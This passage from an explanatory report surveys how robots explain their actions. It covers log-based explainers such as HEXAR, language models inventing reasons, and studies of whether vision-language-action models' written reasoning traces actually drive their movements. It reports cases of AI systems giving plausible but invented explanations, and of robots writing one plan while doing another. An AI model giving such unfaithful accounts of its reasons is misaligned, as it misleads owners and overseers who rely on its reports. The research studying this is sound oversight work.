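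REFLECT is now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 is old, and newer image recognition would probably avoid some of the errors that lowered the scores in the toy kitchen. A later system, RONAR, also summarises key events to explain failures. Its developers compared it with REFLECT in *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024), but had to leave out REFLECT's sound analysis because their robot had no microphone. A more lasting limit is that REFLECT reconstructs events from the outside. It can establish that the pot fell but is less effective at explaining faults in low-level control, such as why the gripper let go.

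### Fitting the answer to the listener

A correct answer can still be tedious if the user has heard it before, so the system in *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues, 2025) records what each user has learned about the robot. After every explanation, a language model lists the facts in it, such as "The robot cannot reach all objects on the table", and the system saves them with the date.

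When the user asks another question, a language model writes a full explanation. The program compares this explanation with the user's record. If it finds related facts, it prompts the model again for a shorter version that refers to what the user already knows. Otherwise the user gets the full explanation.

The amount of shortening depends on how likely the user is to remember the facts. The program estimates this probability as *P* = e^(−λ*t*), where *t* is the time since the user last heard the fact and λ is a rate of forgetting that the designer sets. If a user has a 90% chance of remembering something after a week, the formula gives about 64% after 30 days.

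Gebellí and colleagues simulated users of a kitchen robot and a hospital patrol robot. In the best version, explanations were 39% shorter if the user had heard about the topic a week before and 26% shorter if it had been a month. On new topics, where users still need a full explanation, they were only 3% to 4% shorter.

Another version compared the record with the user's question instead of the full explanation. After a week, it shortened answers by 35% on familiar topics and 32% on new ones, so it cut details the user had never heard. Comparing questions works poorly because the same question can need different answers. The answer to "Why didn't you pick the apple?" may be that the apple was out of reach or that the robot hadn't seen it. Searches of the robot's log probably have the same problem.

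The shortening step works with any method that produces the first explanation, including methods that compute it from a plan. But the program assumes that users learn whatever the robot tells them, and nobody has yet compared its records of what users know with what real users know. The researchers read a tenth of the explanations and found them truthful. They expected this because they had given the model (GPT-4o-mini) a short text containing the cause of each event.

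### Sending the question to a specialist

A robot in a real home has to find the cause itself. Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026), in *HEXAR*, tested whether one language model that reads all the records does this as well as a set of specialised explainers. Their robot was a TIAGo, a wheeled service robot that carried objects, delivered messages and recommended pizzas in a studio flat. Each of its five parts got an explainer of its own:

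| Part of the robot | How its explainer works |
|---|---|
| Task planner | a language model reads the request, the plan, any errors and the status of each step |
| Navigation | a language model reads filtered navigation logs, with examples of possible faults |
| Asking a person for help | a causal model finds what would have changed the outcome, and a language model rewords the result |
| Speech | a fixed sentence reports that an utterance ran out of time |
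| Pizza recommender | a statistical method, LIME, ranks the ingredients by their influence on the choice |

A selector decides which explainer answers. It first checks the robot's latest plan. If a step failed, it chooses the explainer for the part of the robot involved, and if the plan itself was invalid, it chooses the planner's explainer. If it finds neither problem, it passes the question to a language model, which picks the explainer that fits best.

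The researchers created 20 situations. In some they put obstacles in the robot's way, in others they changed its settings or gave it a faulty plan, and in two nothing went wrong. They ran each situation with three versions of the user's request, which gave 60 recordings. For each recording they wrote three questions, from the vague "What happened?" to specific ones such as "Why did it take you so long?" This made 180 pairs of recording and question.

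The researchers compared HEXAR with two alternatives that had access to the same information. In one, a single language model read all the logs and settings. In the other, all five explainers answered every question, and a language model merged their answers.

| Result | HEXAR | One model reads everything | All explainers, merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer contains the real cause | 97% | 73% | 92% |
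| Answer contains a false statement | 7% | 28% | 32% |
| Real cause and nothing false | 93% | 66% | 67% |
| Average time | 1.7 s | 7.9 s | 10.1 s |

The specialised explainers did better than the single model when only the right one answered. When all five answered, they usually found the cause but added so many errors that their overall accuracy was no better than the single model's.

In one situation, the robot couldn't fetch a coffee because it was plugged into its charger, which disables autonomous driving. HEXAR gave only this reason. The merged answer gave it too, but incorrectly added that the robot's plan was wrong because it had skipped the trip to the kitchen. The planner's explainer often reported faults in plans that had none, and this caused most of the errors in the merged answers.

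The selector chose correctly in 179 of the 180 cases. The exception was a question about why the robot hadn't gone to the living room. The planner had left out that step, but the selector chose the navigation explainer, which replied that it did not have enough information. That reply wouldn't help an owner, but it is much better than an invented reason.

The single model did about as well as HEXAR on navigation and planning, where HEXAR's explainers are also language models. It did much worse on requests for help, which involve a longer chain of events and which HEXAR explains with a causal model. The case for specialised explainers is therefore strongest where a technique other than a language model is available.

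The 93% result may not hold in an ordinary home. The same team built the explainers and chose the faults, and the navigation explainer's instructions included a long list of things that could go wrong. All the recordings came from one robot in one flat. Each situation had a single main cause, and this selector picks only one explainer, so if two things went wrong together, an owner might hear about only one of them. Three of the authors judged the answers, and no ordinary users took part. The judges did not know which system had produced each answer and disagreed on only about 1% of them, which makes favouritism less likely.

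Love and colleagues also used a small language model, Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, so that everything could run on a computer with an ordinary graphics card. A stronger model would probably find more causes in a long log, which would help the single-model approach most. Even at 93%, a household that asked three such questions a day would get a false or incomplete answer about three times every two weeks.

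### Why language models invent reasons

A language model learns to continue a text in a likely way. After a "why" question, the likely continuation is a reason, whether or not the robot's log contains one. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a model without the relevant logs may use common phrases unrelated to what the robot did.

In the dishwasher example, such an invention would be very hard to notice. Several of the procedures that compute an explanation fail to mention that the robot's hands would be full. A language model would probably say that the robot opened the door first for this reason, since that is why a person would do so. This explanation is true if the robot's program contains a rule about an empty gripper and invented if a programmer simply wrote the steps in that order, but the owner will find it equally convincing in both cases.

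*Do LLMs Explain or Remember?* (Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether models explain failures from the data or from what they already know. The researchers collected failures of simulated agents, including 44 crashes in Lunar Lander, a well-known test in which a program learns to land a spacecraft. They asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2 to explain each crash from a list of positions, speeds and engine firings. They then removed the name "Lunar Lander", reversed the order of the data and asked again.

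Without the game's name, the explanations from GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 became less correct but were at least as helpful and coherent. DeepSeek-R1's explanations improved on every measure, including correctness. Suntharamoorthy and colleagues conclude that the first two models had probably relied on memorized knowledge of the game. The name may instead have legitimately helped them interpret the numbers. The differences were fairly small, and GPT-5 graded all the answers, including its own, though one of the researchers checked its grades.

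Extra material can also make explanations worse. In the same study, adding the simulation's full documentation to the question lowered the average scores, mostly because the models wrote too much and followed instructions less well. The effect on correctness was small. The problem was more serious in HEXAR's results, where irrelevant information led to false statements. A model given details of the plan along with a question about a failure may well look for a fault in the plan.

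### Keeping answers to what the log supports

HEXAR provides the best evidence that selecting the relevant source before any model writes the answer makes false statements less common. With the same five explainers, selection reduced the share of answers containing a false statement from 32% to 7%.

Templates are safer still. A template is a sentence that a programmer wrote in advance, with gaps for values from the log, so a template such as "I stopped speaking because my message took longer than … seconds" can't add a second reason. But it is only as reliable as the check that triggers it, and someone has to foresee every fault; HEXAR's speech explainer covers only one.

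A more flexible method restricts the facts and lets the language model choose only the wording. In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) store the robot's experience in an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines kinds of things and the relations between them. Each fact has three parts, for example "plan X", "is more expensive than" and "plan Y". Logical rules derive further facts from the stored ones.

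Their robot arm and a person inspected trays of 12 computer drive cases. For each of 18 runs, the program stored the duration, the number of inspections and how often the robot had been unsure. For each measure, it then found the narrowest range that contained at least 68% of the runs, and it counted a run as typical if all three values fell within these ranges.

To compare two runs, a program retrieves the relevant facts and joins them into a text that is accurate but almost unreadable. One begins "'Plan X' is cheaper plan than and is shorter plan than". A language model with 20 billion parameters then rewrites it as "Plan X is cheaper, faster, shorter, and better than Plan Y." Rewriting reduced the average length of the most detailed comparisons by 93%, from 1,789 words to 132, and that of the least detailed by 33%.

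It is less clear whether the rewritten text stays true. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues measured this by counting the words it shared with the original, and the average similarity was between 0.71 and 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. But this measure can't detect a reversed comparison, because "plan X is faster than plan Y" and "plan Y is faster than plan X" contain the same words and would score 1. A short invented reason would also hardly change the score. The formal vocabulary guarantees that the model receives consistent facts, but somebody still has to check that the model's text matches them.

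One way to check is to make the model link each statement to a log entry. In the dishwasher example, the result might look like this:

| Statement in the draft answer | Supporting entry |
|---|---|
| "The dishwasher was closed." | stored fact at 18:02:12.3, from image 417 |
| "I can't open it while I'm holding cups." | reason at 18:02:12.4 |
| "I also wanted to save battery." | none |

A program can delete the third statement before the owner hears it, and an engineer can follow the links from the other two statements back to the log. It is easy to check that a log entry exists but harder to check that it supports the statement, and a second language model used for this check can also make mistakes. Even a well-supported statement may be irrelevant. If the log showed a low battery, the third statement would have an entry to link to, even though the battery did not influence the robot's decision.

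Duits, El Moutaouakil and Malavolta (2026) used instructions of this kind in *Can Large Language Models Assist the Comprehension of ROS2 Software Architectures?* They gave nine commercial models from 2025 a complete description of a robot's software, told them not to guess, and asked them to cite where in the description each answer came from. Only 300 of 11,070 answers were wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro made no mistakes, and the weakest model, GPT-4.1, was right 95% of the time.

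Of the 300 errors, 249 concerned the largest of the three systems, a robot arm with 40 programs. Almost all were about whether two programs exchanged messages. The results are encouraging for engineers who want to question a robot's software in plain language, but the questions covered only how the programs were connected, not why a robot had done something. All the models received the same instructions, so the experiment can't show how much the ban on guessing or the references contributed.

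### Tests with newer models

Tests with the strongest models of late 2026 are scarce, and none appears to repeat HEXAR's comparison. *Learning to Live* (2026), a small case study by the robot maker AgiBot, is the most recent relevant work. It describes a robot that recorded its surroundings for 24 hours. A small model screened the video, normally at one image per second, and selected which moments to save. The system kept the original images with written records of people, places, objects and events, so it could go back to an image if a later question concerned a detail missing from those records.

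The system then used this memory to answer everyday questions about people, objects and activities. These cover much of what people want to know, since questions about what happened during a task were the largest category in Wachowiak and colleagues' dataset. But AgiBot's researchers describe the case study as a small-scale illustration, so it can't provide an error rate.

The AgiBot questions did not cover the robot's own reasons, and a stronger model can't recover a reason that nobody recorded. If a vision-language-action model controls the robot, a language model may accurately describe the robot's actions from the log, but any reasons it gives for them are guesses.

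## Robots that write out their reasoning before they act

Some vision-language-action models now write a reasoning trace, a few sentences that appear to give their reasons, before the robot moves. Because the trace comes first, it could help produce the action, as SHRDLU's tree of goals did. In some experiments since late 2025, it clearly has helped. In others, robots wrote one plan and carried out another, or moved in much the same way whatever the trace contained.

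### From image to text to movement

A reasoning model first writes about the scene and what to do next, whereas an ordinary vision-language-action model goes straight to movement. The reasoning model writes a word or part of a word at a time, as a chatbot does, then computes a short stretch of movement from the images, the instruction and its own text. DeepThinkVLA, a research model for robot arms, computes ten small movements at this step, then takes in new images and writes out new reasoning.

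For the dishwasher job, the trace might be "The dishwasher is closed and I can't open it while holding cups, so I will go there first." The robot could give the owner the explanation they want just by reading this aloud.

Let *o* stand for what the network receives (the images and the instruction), *z* for the trace and *a* for the movement. The probability that the network writes a certain trace and then makes a certain movement is

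*p*(*a*, *z* | *o*) = *p*(*z* | *o*) × *p*(*a* | *z*, *o*)

The first factor is the chance of writing that trace, given the images and the instruction. The second is the chance of making that movement, given the images, the instruction and the trace. If the network has an 80% chance of writing the trace about the closed dishwasher, and a 90% chance of driving to the dishwasher after writing that trace, the chance of both is 72%.

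The weak point is that the second factor contains *o* as well as *z*. The images and the instruction are still available when the network computes the movement, so it can use them directly and ignore the text. Two invented controllers show why this is hard to notice:

| Image | Text before the movement | Controller that uses the text | Controller that ignores the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| closed door | its own: "The door is closed, so I go to the dishwasher." | dishwasher | dishwasher |
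| open door | its own: "The door is open, so I fetch the cups." | table | table |
| closed door | an engineer's: "The door is open, so I fetch the cups." | table | dishwasher |

In ordinary use, only the first two rows occur. Both robots write sensible text and do what they wrote, but only the first robot's trace is faithful. An engineer can see the difference by replacing the text and keeping the image the same.

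The usual training doesn't rule out the second controller. The network learns to imitate recorded demonstrations, and the training measures its errors in the text and in the movement separately. The reasons in the text also come from a labeller, not the demonstrator. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) say in *Do What You Say* that most collections of demonstrations contain a single instruction for each recording. They therefore had Google's Gemini watch the videos and write a plan for each stage, then checked the results by hand. A network trained on such text learns to write what a labeller would consider a sensible plan for the movement.

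### Gemini Robotics and Alpamayo

Two large developers present reasoning text as a way to make robots easier to understand. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced Gemini Robotics 1.5, which could reason in natural language before it moved. The company has said this ability makes robots' decisions "more transparent in natural language". According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2*, the next version "can explain its approach while performing an action".

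Parada (2026) announced the newest version in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* on 10 November, and it is available only to the company's robotics partners. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026) reports that it includes a method that reviews the robot's reasoning during a task so that the robot avoids hazards. In DeepMind's tests, safe completion of tasks rose by 33% with obstacles nearby and by 43% with people nearby. The reasoning is evidently useful for safety, but these gains don't establish that the text determines the movement, because a review that only stops the robot when the text looks dangerous would also produce such gains.

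Google also offers a separate planning model, which *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes as a high-level brain for robots. It talks with people, plans the steps and passes each one to a vision-language-action model that moves the robot. An engineer can read these commands, as in a modular robot, but the reasons the planning model gives for them are still a language model's own account.

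NVIDIA makes stronger claims for Alpamayo, its family of models for self-driving vehicles. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the paper on the first model, introduced "Chain of Causation" traces, which link a driving decision to its causes in the scene. NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, a fact sheet from August 2026, describes the trace as a "human-readable causal explanation" that makes driving decisions "inspectable and auditable". NVIDIA proposes that passengers could hear the reasoning and ask questions, and that engineers could use the traces to validate the vehicle's safety. It says a trace can also help show whether a failure began in perceiving the scene, reasoning or generating the movement.

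In the largest model, Alpamayo 2 Super, a reasoner with 32 billion parameters processes the video and writes the trace, and a much smaller "action expert" computes the vehicle's path for the next 6.4 seconds. The action expert works from the reasoner's internal representation, which contains information from both the cameras and the text. The camera information can therefore affect the path without passing through the text, which is the bypass in the formula. The path may still depend on the text, but nothing in the design forces it to.

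In NVIDIA's sample code, the model answers questions about the scene in a separate run from the one that computes the car's path. If a passenger asks why the car slowed down, the answer is new text that played no part in slowing the car.

NVIDIA trained the Alpamayo models partly by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for good reasoning and for reasoning that agreed with the movement. By NVIDIA's figures, this improved the first model's reasoning quality by 45% and the agreement between its reasoning and movement by 37%. A newer tool, AlpaJudge, scores reasoning traces. Developers have calibrated its scores against human judgements, and the scores can serve as rewards in training. Rewarding agreement with the movement is a step towards faithfulness, but text rewarded for high human ratings becomes more plausible, which may not help at all if the path doesn't depend on the text.

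Alpamayo 2 Edge, the in-vehicle version, writes a trace only when needed, according to NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026). This saves computing time in routine driving. But if the network treats a dangerous situation as routine, an accident investigator may find no trace for the most important seconds. In December 2026, NVIDIA (2026) extended this model to humanoids and other mobile robots, where it turns camera images and verbal instructions into points along a route.

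Few members of the public are likely to have heard an explanation from Alpamayo yet. The Swedish trucking company Einride plans to run the model in "shadow mode", without control of the vehicle, and to evaluate it on live roads in the second half of 2027, according to CNA's *Einride expands Nvidia partnership to deploy AI reasoning model for self-driving trucks*.

### What a faithful trace would have to do

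In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish two properties of reasoning that developers tend to conflate in their claims. Reasoning is functional if it makes the robot perform better, and faithful if the robot's actions depend on it. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. For example, learning to describe kitchens could make a network better at recognising a closed door, even if its movements never depended on the words.

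Their definition of faithfulness divides a trace into three steps: a description of the scene (*z*₁), a justification (*z*₂) and a decision (*z*₃). Suppose a fallen tree blocks the road. The description might be that a tree blocks this lane and the next lane is clear, the justification that the car may cross the dashed line to get past, and the decision to change lanes. In a faithful model, each step depends only on the one before it:

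*p*(*a*, *z* | *o*) = *p*(*z*₁ | *o*) × *p*(*z*₂ | *z*₁) × *p*(*z*₃ | *z*₂) × *p*(*a* | *z*₃)

The last factor no longer contains *o*, so the images can affect the movement only through the text.

The researchers also state this as a test. An engineer overwrites one step of the trace, an intervention written as do(*z*ₖ = *z*′ₖ), and lets the model continue. The model is faithful if

*p*(*a* | do(*z*ₖ = *z*′ₖ), *o*, earlier steps) = the average of *p*(*a* | *z*₃) over the later steps that would follow from *z*′ₖ

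The robot must act as if it had reached the new step itself. If an engineer changes the decision from "keep to the lane" to "turn right", the car has to turn right, even though going straight still suits the road in the image. The third row of the table of invented controllers describes the same test in a kitchen.

Taken literally, this standard is too strict for a robot. The words "turn right" don't specify the curve of the road, and "pick up the cup" doesn't give the cup's position to the nearest millimetre. A network that received only three sentences of text, and no images, would miss the cup. A more reasonable requirement is that the text determines which action the robot takes, though the robot may still use the images to carry it out.

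### Plans that the robot does not carry out

The easiest failure to observe is a robot acting differently from its written plan. Wu, Li and colleagues studied this in simulation with a robot arm at a table. In one example, the written plan was to pick up a can of soup, but the arm grasped the cream cheese. On familiar tasks, the written plans were always correct, and most failures happened because the movement didn't achieve what the plan described.

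Wu and colleagues call this a lack of faithfulness, but it differs from the fault Foutter and colleagues define. A robot that plans to pick up the soup and knocks it over may have followed its plan clumsily. The effect on the owner is similar, because "I am picking up the soup" turns out to be false. The difference matters to an engineer, because a clumsy arm needs better motor control, while a robot that ignores its plan needs different training.

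Their remedy works while the robot is running and doesn't retrain it:

1. The network writes a plan for the next step.
2. It generates up to ten possible sequences of movements.
3. A simulator predicts how each sequence would end.
4. A second model, GPT-4o, compares the predicted final image with the plan.
5. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

Success on familiar tasks rose to between 94% and 97%. The benefit was larger on new combinations of skills, where the method did up to 15% better than earlier ones. For example, after training on putting items A and B in a basket, and on putting in C alone, the robot had to put in A and C. When the researchers changed the camera's viewpoint and the background, the method succeeded in only 45% of trials, but that was over 17% better than the next-best method.

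The selection step also makes the movement depend on the text. If the plan mentions soup, the program rejects a sequence that ends with cream cheese in the gripper, however the network produced it. An engineer can verify this from the program without examining the network's internals. But the program checks only the outcome. If the plan also gave a reason, such as "because the soup is nearer", the program would not check the reason and would accept any sequence that picked up the soup. The method also needs an accurate prediction of each outcome, which the researchers got by running copies of the simulated table. A robot in a real kitchen would need a learned model of that kitchen, and the model would make some mistakes.

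### Training for consistency

Foutter and colleagues first asked whether a model that learns to drive better also learns to reason better. They compared two versions of an Alpamayo model, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after, on 200 driving scenes. An annotator judged whether each version's text matched the scene, and the researchers measured how far each planned path was from the one a human driver had taken.

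Steering improved most reliably when the text had improved too. But it also improved in some cases where neither version's text matched the scene, or where the earlier version's text was better. The model's driving could therefore improve without better written reasons. This is suggestive evidence at most, because splitting 200 scenes into several categories leaves few in each, and the researchers compared the texts without replacing any. They call the connection between reasoning and driving inconclusive.

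They then trained a driving model of their own to be consistent. A critic, which they named Pinocchio, makes five checks on every trace:

- Does the description match the image?
- Does the justification follow from the description?
- Does the decision follow from the justification?
- Does the movement carry out the decision?
- Does the movement also fit the justification?

A trace counts as consistent only if it passes all five. Pinocchio learned from the verdicts of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check. During reinforcement learning, the driving model received a reward for satisfying the critic as well as one for an accurate path. The researchers tested it on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, after training on scenes from the United States:

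| Training | Consistent traces | Path error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 27.7% | 6.12 |
| Reward for an accurate path | 43.4% | 4.17 |
| Reward for reasoning that agrees with an expert's | 57.5% | 4.28 |
| Rewards for an accurate path and for satisfying Pinocchio | 61.4% | 4.32 |

The critic's advantage was 18 percentage points over training for accuracy alone and 4 points over the best alternative, but the path error was about 4% larger than with the most accurate training method. The second row also qualifies the result from the 200 scenes, because training only for accuracy made the reasoning much more consistent than imitation had. Better driving and better reasoning often go together, but developers can't assume they will.

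Even the best model failed at least one check in almost four traces out of ten. The gain came mainly from closer agreement between the text and the movement. The model passed the first check, whether the description matches the image, 69% of the time, compared with 77% for the alternative in the third row. A passenger would therefore hear quite a few descriptions of things that weren't there. Gemini supplied both the critic's training labels and the final marks, so part of the improvement may come from learning to write what Gemini scores highly.

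A more serious problem is that consistency doesn't prove faithfulness. The invented controller that doesn't use its text would pass all five checks, because it responds to the same door that the text describes. Foutter and colleagues likewise point out that a faithful model must be consistent, but a consistent model may still compute its actions without using the reasoning.

Their last experiment comes closer to testing causes. They used Gemini to add a hazard to 66 of the German scenes, such as a fire on the road, a vehicle coming the wrong way or a falling cyclist. They then checked whether the model recognised the hazard in its text and responded to it in its path, with the two in agreement. The model trained with Pinocchio did so in 7.6% of cases and Alpamayo 1.5 in 4.6%, which the paper reports as a 1.6-fold improvement. That is about five successes against three, a difference that could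 easily be due to chance.

When text and path were scored separately, the model trained with Pinocchio changed its path appropriately in 31.8% of the scenes but responded to the hazard in its text in only 18.2%. In at least nine of the 66 scenes, then, the car reacted to a hazard that its text had not addressed. Alpamayo 1.5 sometimes failed in the opposite way. When a cyclist appeared in the road, it wrote a plan to yield but produced a path that steered without slowing down.

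### Replacing the text to see whether the robot follows it

Two 2026 studies ran the decisive test on DeepThinkVLA and seem to disagree. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, a March study since revised, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) gave the simulated robot arm a wrong instruction and then tried to undo the effect through its reasoning trace.

The researchers used ten tasks set in the same scene, so the image doesn't reveal which one the robot should do. A program replaced the object in the instruction, for example changing "turn on the stove" to "turn on the cream cheese box". When the robot reasoned from the wrong instruction, it completed the intended task in 11.5% of attempts. When the researchers kept the wrong instruction but inserted the reasoning trace that the model writes for the correct one, success rose to 59.3%.

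Each figure comes from 600 attempts, and all ten tasks improved, by between 10 and 87 percentage points. The correct instruction could affect the robot's movement only through the inserted text, so the text must have changed what the robot did. But the robot's success rate was still 38 points below the 97.3% it achieved when nothing was wrong. Trinh and colleagues had predicted a gap of 5 to 15 points. Correcting the text also helped in an earlier experiment by Zawalski and colleagues, in which a different robot's success rate on its hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80% after the researchers rewrote its reasoning using human feedback.

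*When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, October 2026) found that making a robot's written reasoning more accurate had almost no benefit for its success rate. The study used a monitor that reads the images and the unfinished reasoning, then estimates whether the finished reasoning will be correct. If the estimate is low, the monitor steers the model towards different words. DeepThinkVLA's statements about whether it was holding an object were correct 69% of the time without the monitor and 90% with it. The robot's success rate over 1,509 simulated attempts was 78.9% without the monitor and 78.3% with it.

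In one case, the model wrote that it had grasped the cream cheese while its gripper was still moving toward it. The researchers replaced this with a correct statement, and the movement hardly changed. They also ran the same 100 attempts under four conditions. The robot succeeded in 86% of attempts with its own written reasoning, 89% with correct reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text. The sample is too small to rule out a difference of up to about 10 points, but there is no sign that correct text helped.

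The gripper also followed the text poorly. When the trace included an intention to grasp or release something, the gripper moved that way within the next ten steps in only 9.0% of cases. It moved the opposite way in 14.9% and didn't move noticeably in the rest. Some of the cases without noticeable movement may not be failures, since the trace can include an intention to grasp a pot while the arm is still travelling towards it. The opposite movements are harder to explain by this delay.

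The two results can both hold because the inserted text did a different job in each study:

| | Trinh and colleagues | Karnik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | wrong | correct |
| Example of what the correct text adds | which object the task is about | whether the gripper is holding the object |
| Other source of that information | none | the camera images |
| Success with the robot's own trace | 11.5% | 86% |
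| Success with a correct trace | 59.3% | 89% |

In the first study, the robot could learn the goal only from words, and only the trace had the correct ones. In the second, the instruction already gave the goal, and the robot's two cameras, one on its wrist, could show whether the gripper was empty, so the text repeated information that the network had from a better source. In the formula, *p*(*a* | *z*, *o*) depends strongly on *z* when *o* leaves the goal open, and weakly when *o* already determines what to do. This is an inference from two studies with different tasks. Correcting both kinds of statement on the same tasks would test it directly.

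Alpamayo 1.5 is an exception to this rule. Karnik and colleagues also applied their monitor to this model, and it did respond to corrected text about things its cameras could see. In one scene, the car was approaching a yellow left-turn arrow, but its trace described the green light for traffic going straight, and it kept going. When the researchers inserted text about the yellow arrow, the car slowed to a stop. On 300 difficult simulated drives, the monitor reduced the collision rate from 15.3% to 10.7%, or from 46 drives to 32. The network stayed the same, so the difference must come from the text.

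The researchers picked those 300 drives because the car strayed far from the correct path on the first attempt, so a second attempt would probably look better by luck alone. But another method that also reran these drives, choosing the best of four complete traces, left the collision rate at 15.3%. Over all 888 drives, the monitor's effect on collisions was small and may be due to chance.

Working out which traffic light applies to which lane takes some interpretation, and Alpamayo may do part of it in its written reasoning. Its training also rewarded agreement between text and movement, but that can't be the whole explanation, because DeepThinkVLA also used reinforcement learning to make its actions depend more on its reasoning.

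An owner can reasonably treat a trace as better evidence of what a robot is trying to do than of why. If the owner says "deal with the cups" and the robot writes "I will put them in the dishwasher", that text may well determine what it does next. The robot may also write "The dishwasher is closed", which is the part that answers the owner's question. But that sentence may not have affected the drive to the dishwasher, because the network can take the same fact straight from the image.

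An engineer who can run the model can replace one statement in the trace and see whether the movement changes, instead of relying on such general rules. This test should be run for each kind of statement that the robot will make to users, because the results for DeepThinkVLA's goals are weak evidence about its reports on its gripper. Neither set of results can replace a test of another model.

### Reasoning that nobody can read

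Some developers are giving up written reasoning altogether. In *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) argue that language is poorly suited to controlling movement. A step such as "put the cup in the rack" covers many short movements, so it gives little guidance about the next half-second. Words are also a poor way to express exact positions and forces.

Their model reasons in vectors, which are lists of numbers inside the network, and never turns them into words. Before the robot moves, the model produces a small set of these vectors one after another, so that later ones can build on earlier ones. It then uses the whole set to generate the movement. During training, a second copy of the model receives the same vectors and must use them to predict the correct movement. This is meant to ensure that the vectors contain information that is useful to another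 network as well.

On two real robots, the method's average success rate on parts of tasks was 40.4% and 26.3% higher than that of π0.5, a strong conventional model. In simulation, the gains were largest when the researchers moved the objects (average success rose from 26.8% to 39.3%) or changed the goal (from 24.8% to 37.1%). A robot that only repeats memorised movements would fail in both situations, so the vectors seem to help the robot adapt.

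The researchers also removed some of the shortcuts that let the network generate movement without using its reasoning, so the vectors may have more influence on the robot's actions than many written traces do. The researchers want a robot's reasoning to be "verifiable", by which they mean that a second network can act on it, but a person can't check the vectors by reading them.

A robot that reasons in vectors instead of words has no running account to read aloud to non-experts. A second program would have to write one, either from the robot's log or by learning to translate the vectors, and that program might invent reasons. A written trace at least gives the owner the words that the network had available when the robot moved.

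How much experts lose without the text depends on how much it influenced the robot. DeepThinkVLA's statements about its gripper were often wrong and made little difference, so an engineer would hardly miss them. A statement of the goal is more valuable. If a robot writes "turn on the cream cheese box", an engineer can see that it has misunderstood the instruction, correct the text and often rescue the task. A monitor like Karnik and colleagues' also needs text as input. An accident investigator would lose a searchable record of what the robot was apparently trying to do.

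Experts could still save the vectors, copy them from one run into another to see whether the robot's behaviour changes, or examine them with the tools researchers use on the rest of the network. This is slower than reading a sentence, but it avoids the risk that someone will accept a written explanation just because it sounds reasonable.

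## How experts look inside a learned robot controller

An expert who doubts a robot's spoken explanation or written reasoning trace can examine the controller directly. In a modular robot, the expert can read messages and rerun programs. In a vision-language-action model, the expert works with the numbers the network computes as it turns images into movement. Researchers have only recently begun to do this with robots, and so far they have been better at changing what a robot does than at explaining why it does it.

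### The usual tools for modular robots

Suppose a kitchen robot closes the dishwasher door on its owner's hand. If the robot is modular and saved its messages, an engineer can replay them. ROS 2, the framework that many modular robots use, includes a tool that records messages and replays them in the same order and at the same pace. The engineer sends the recorded camera images to the perception program alone and checks its output. If the program reports that the doorway is clear, the fault lies in perception. If it reports a hand, the engineer passes that report to the planner and checks how the planner responds.

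Sometimes an expert can tell from the plan alone whether what the camera detected affected the robot's action. If the plan doesn't require the doorway to be clear before the robot closes the door, the robot would have closed it whatever the camera detected.

To find out what would have happened if the robot had acted differently, the engineer needs a simulator, because the recorded images in a replay stay the same however the robot moves. A simulator computes new images and contacts as the simulated robot moves. In it, the engineer can make the perception program report the hand half a second earlier and see whether the door stops in time. The result is only as accurate as the simulator's model of the door's weight and the motor's braking.

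Methods for interpreting vision-language-action models fall far short of this, as Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*.

### Activations and directions

A vision-language-action model processes its input in a series of stages called layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every small patch of the image, every piece of the instruction and every part of the coming movement. In OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion parameters, each list has 4,096 numbers. An engineer can obtain the activations later by feeding recorded observations into a copy of the network, as *Progress Probes P²* (2026) describes.

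A single number in a network layer usually has no clear meaning. The network represents more things than the layer has numbers, so it spreads each thing over many numbers, and each number contributes to many things. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are fixed combinations of the numbers.

Suppose a layer had only two numbers, and a hand in the doorway pushed them up in the ratio 3 to 4. The direction for "hand in the doorway" would be (0.6, 0.8). To measure how strongly an activation points that way, the engineer multiplies each number in the activation by the matching number in the direction and adds the results. The activation (3, 4) gives 0.6×3 + 0.8×4 = 5, a strong sign of a hand, while (4, −3) gives 0.6×4 − 0.8×3 = 0, which is no sign of one.

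A linear probe is a simple program that finds such a direction from labelled examples. The engineer labels many recordings "hand" or "no hand", and training finds the mixture that best separates them. A successful probe shows that the information is in the network, but the network may not use it. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026), probes identified which kind of instruction a robot model had received, such as a correct or an empty one, with over 99% accuracy. Yet one of the models, OpenVLA-OFT, could complete most of one set of simulated tasks from the scene alone. It completed 96% of them when the instruction was empty, compared with 100% when it was correct.

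### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what the engineer thought of looking for. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that searches for directions without any labels. It learns a long list of directions, called features, and tries to rebuild every activation by adding up just a few of them. If *x* is the activation, *uᵢ* the direction of feature *i*, and *αᵢ* the strength of that feature (zero or more), the rebuilt activation is

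*x̂* = *b* + *α*₁*u*₁ + *α*₂*u*₂ + …

where *b* is a constant list of numbers. Training makes the following sum as small as possible:

|*x* − *x̂*|² + *λ*(*α*₁ + *α*₂ + …)

The first part penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises using many features, and the designer sets its weight, *λ*.

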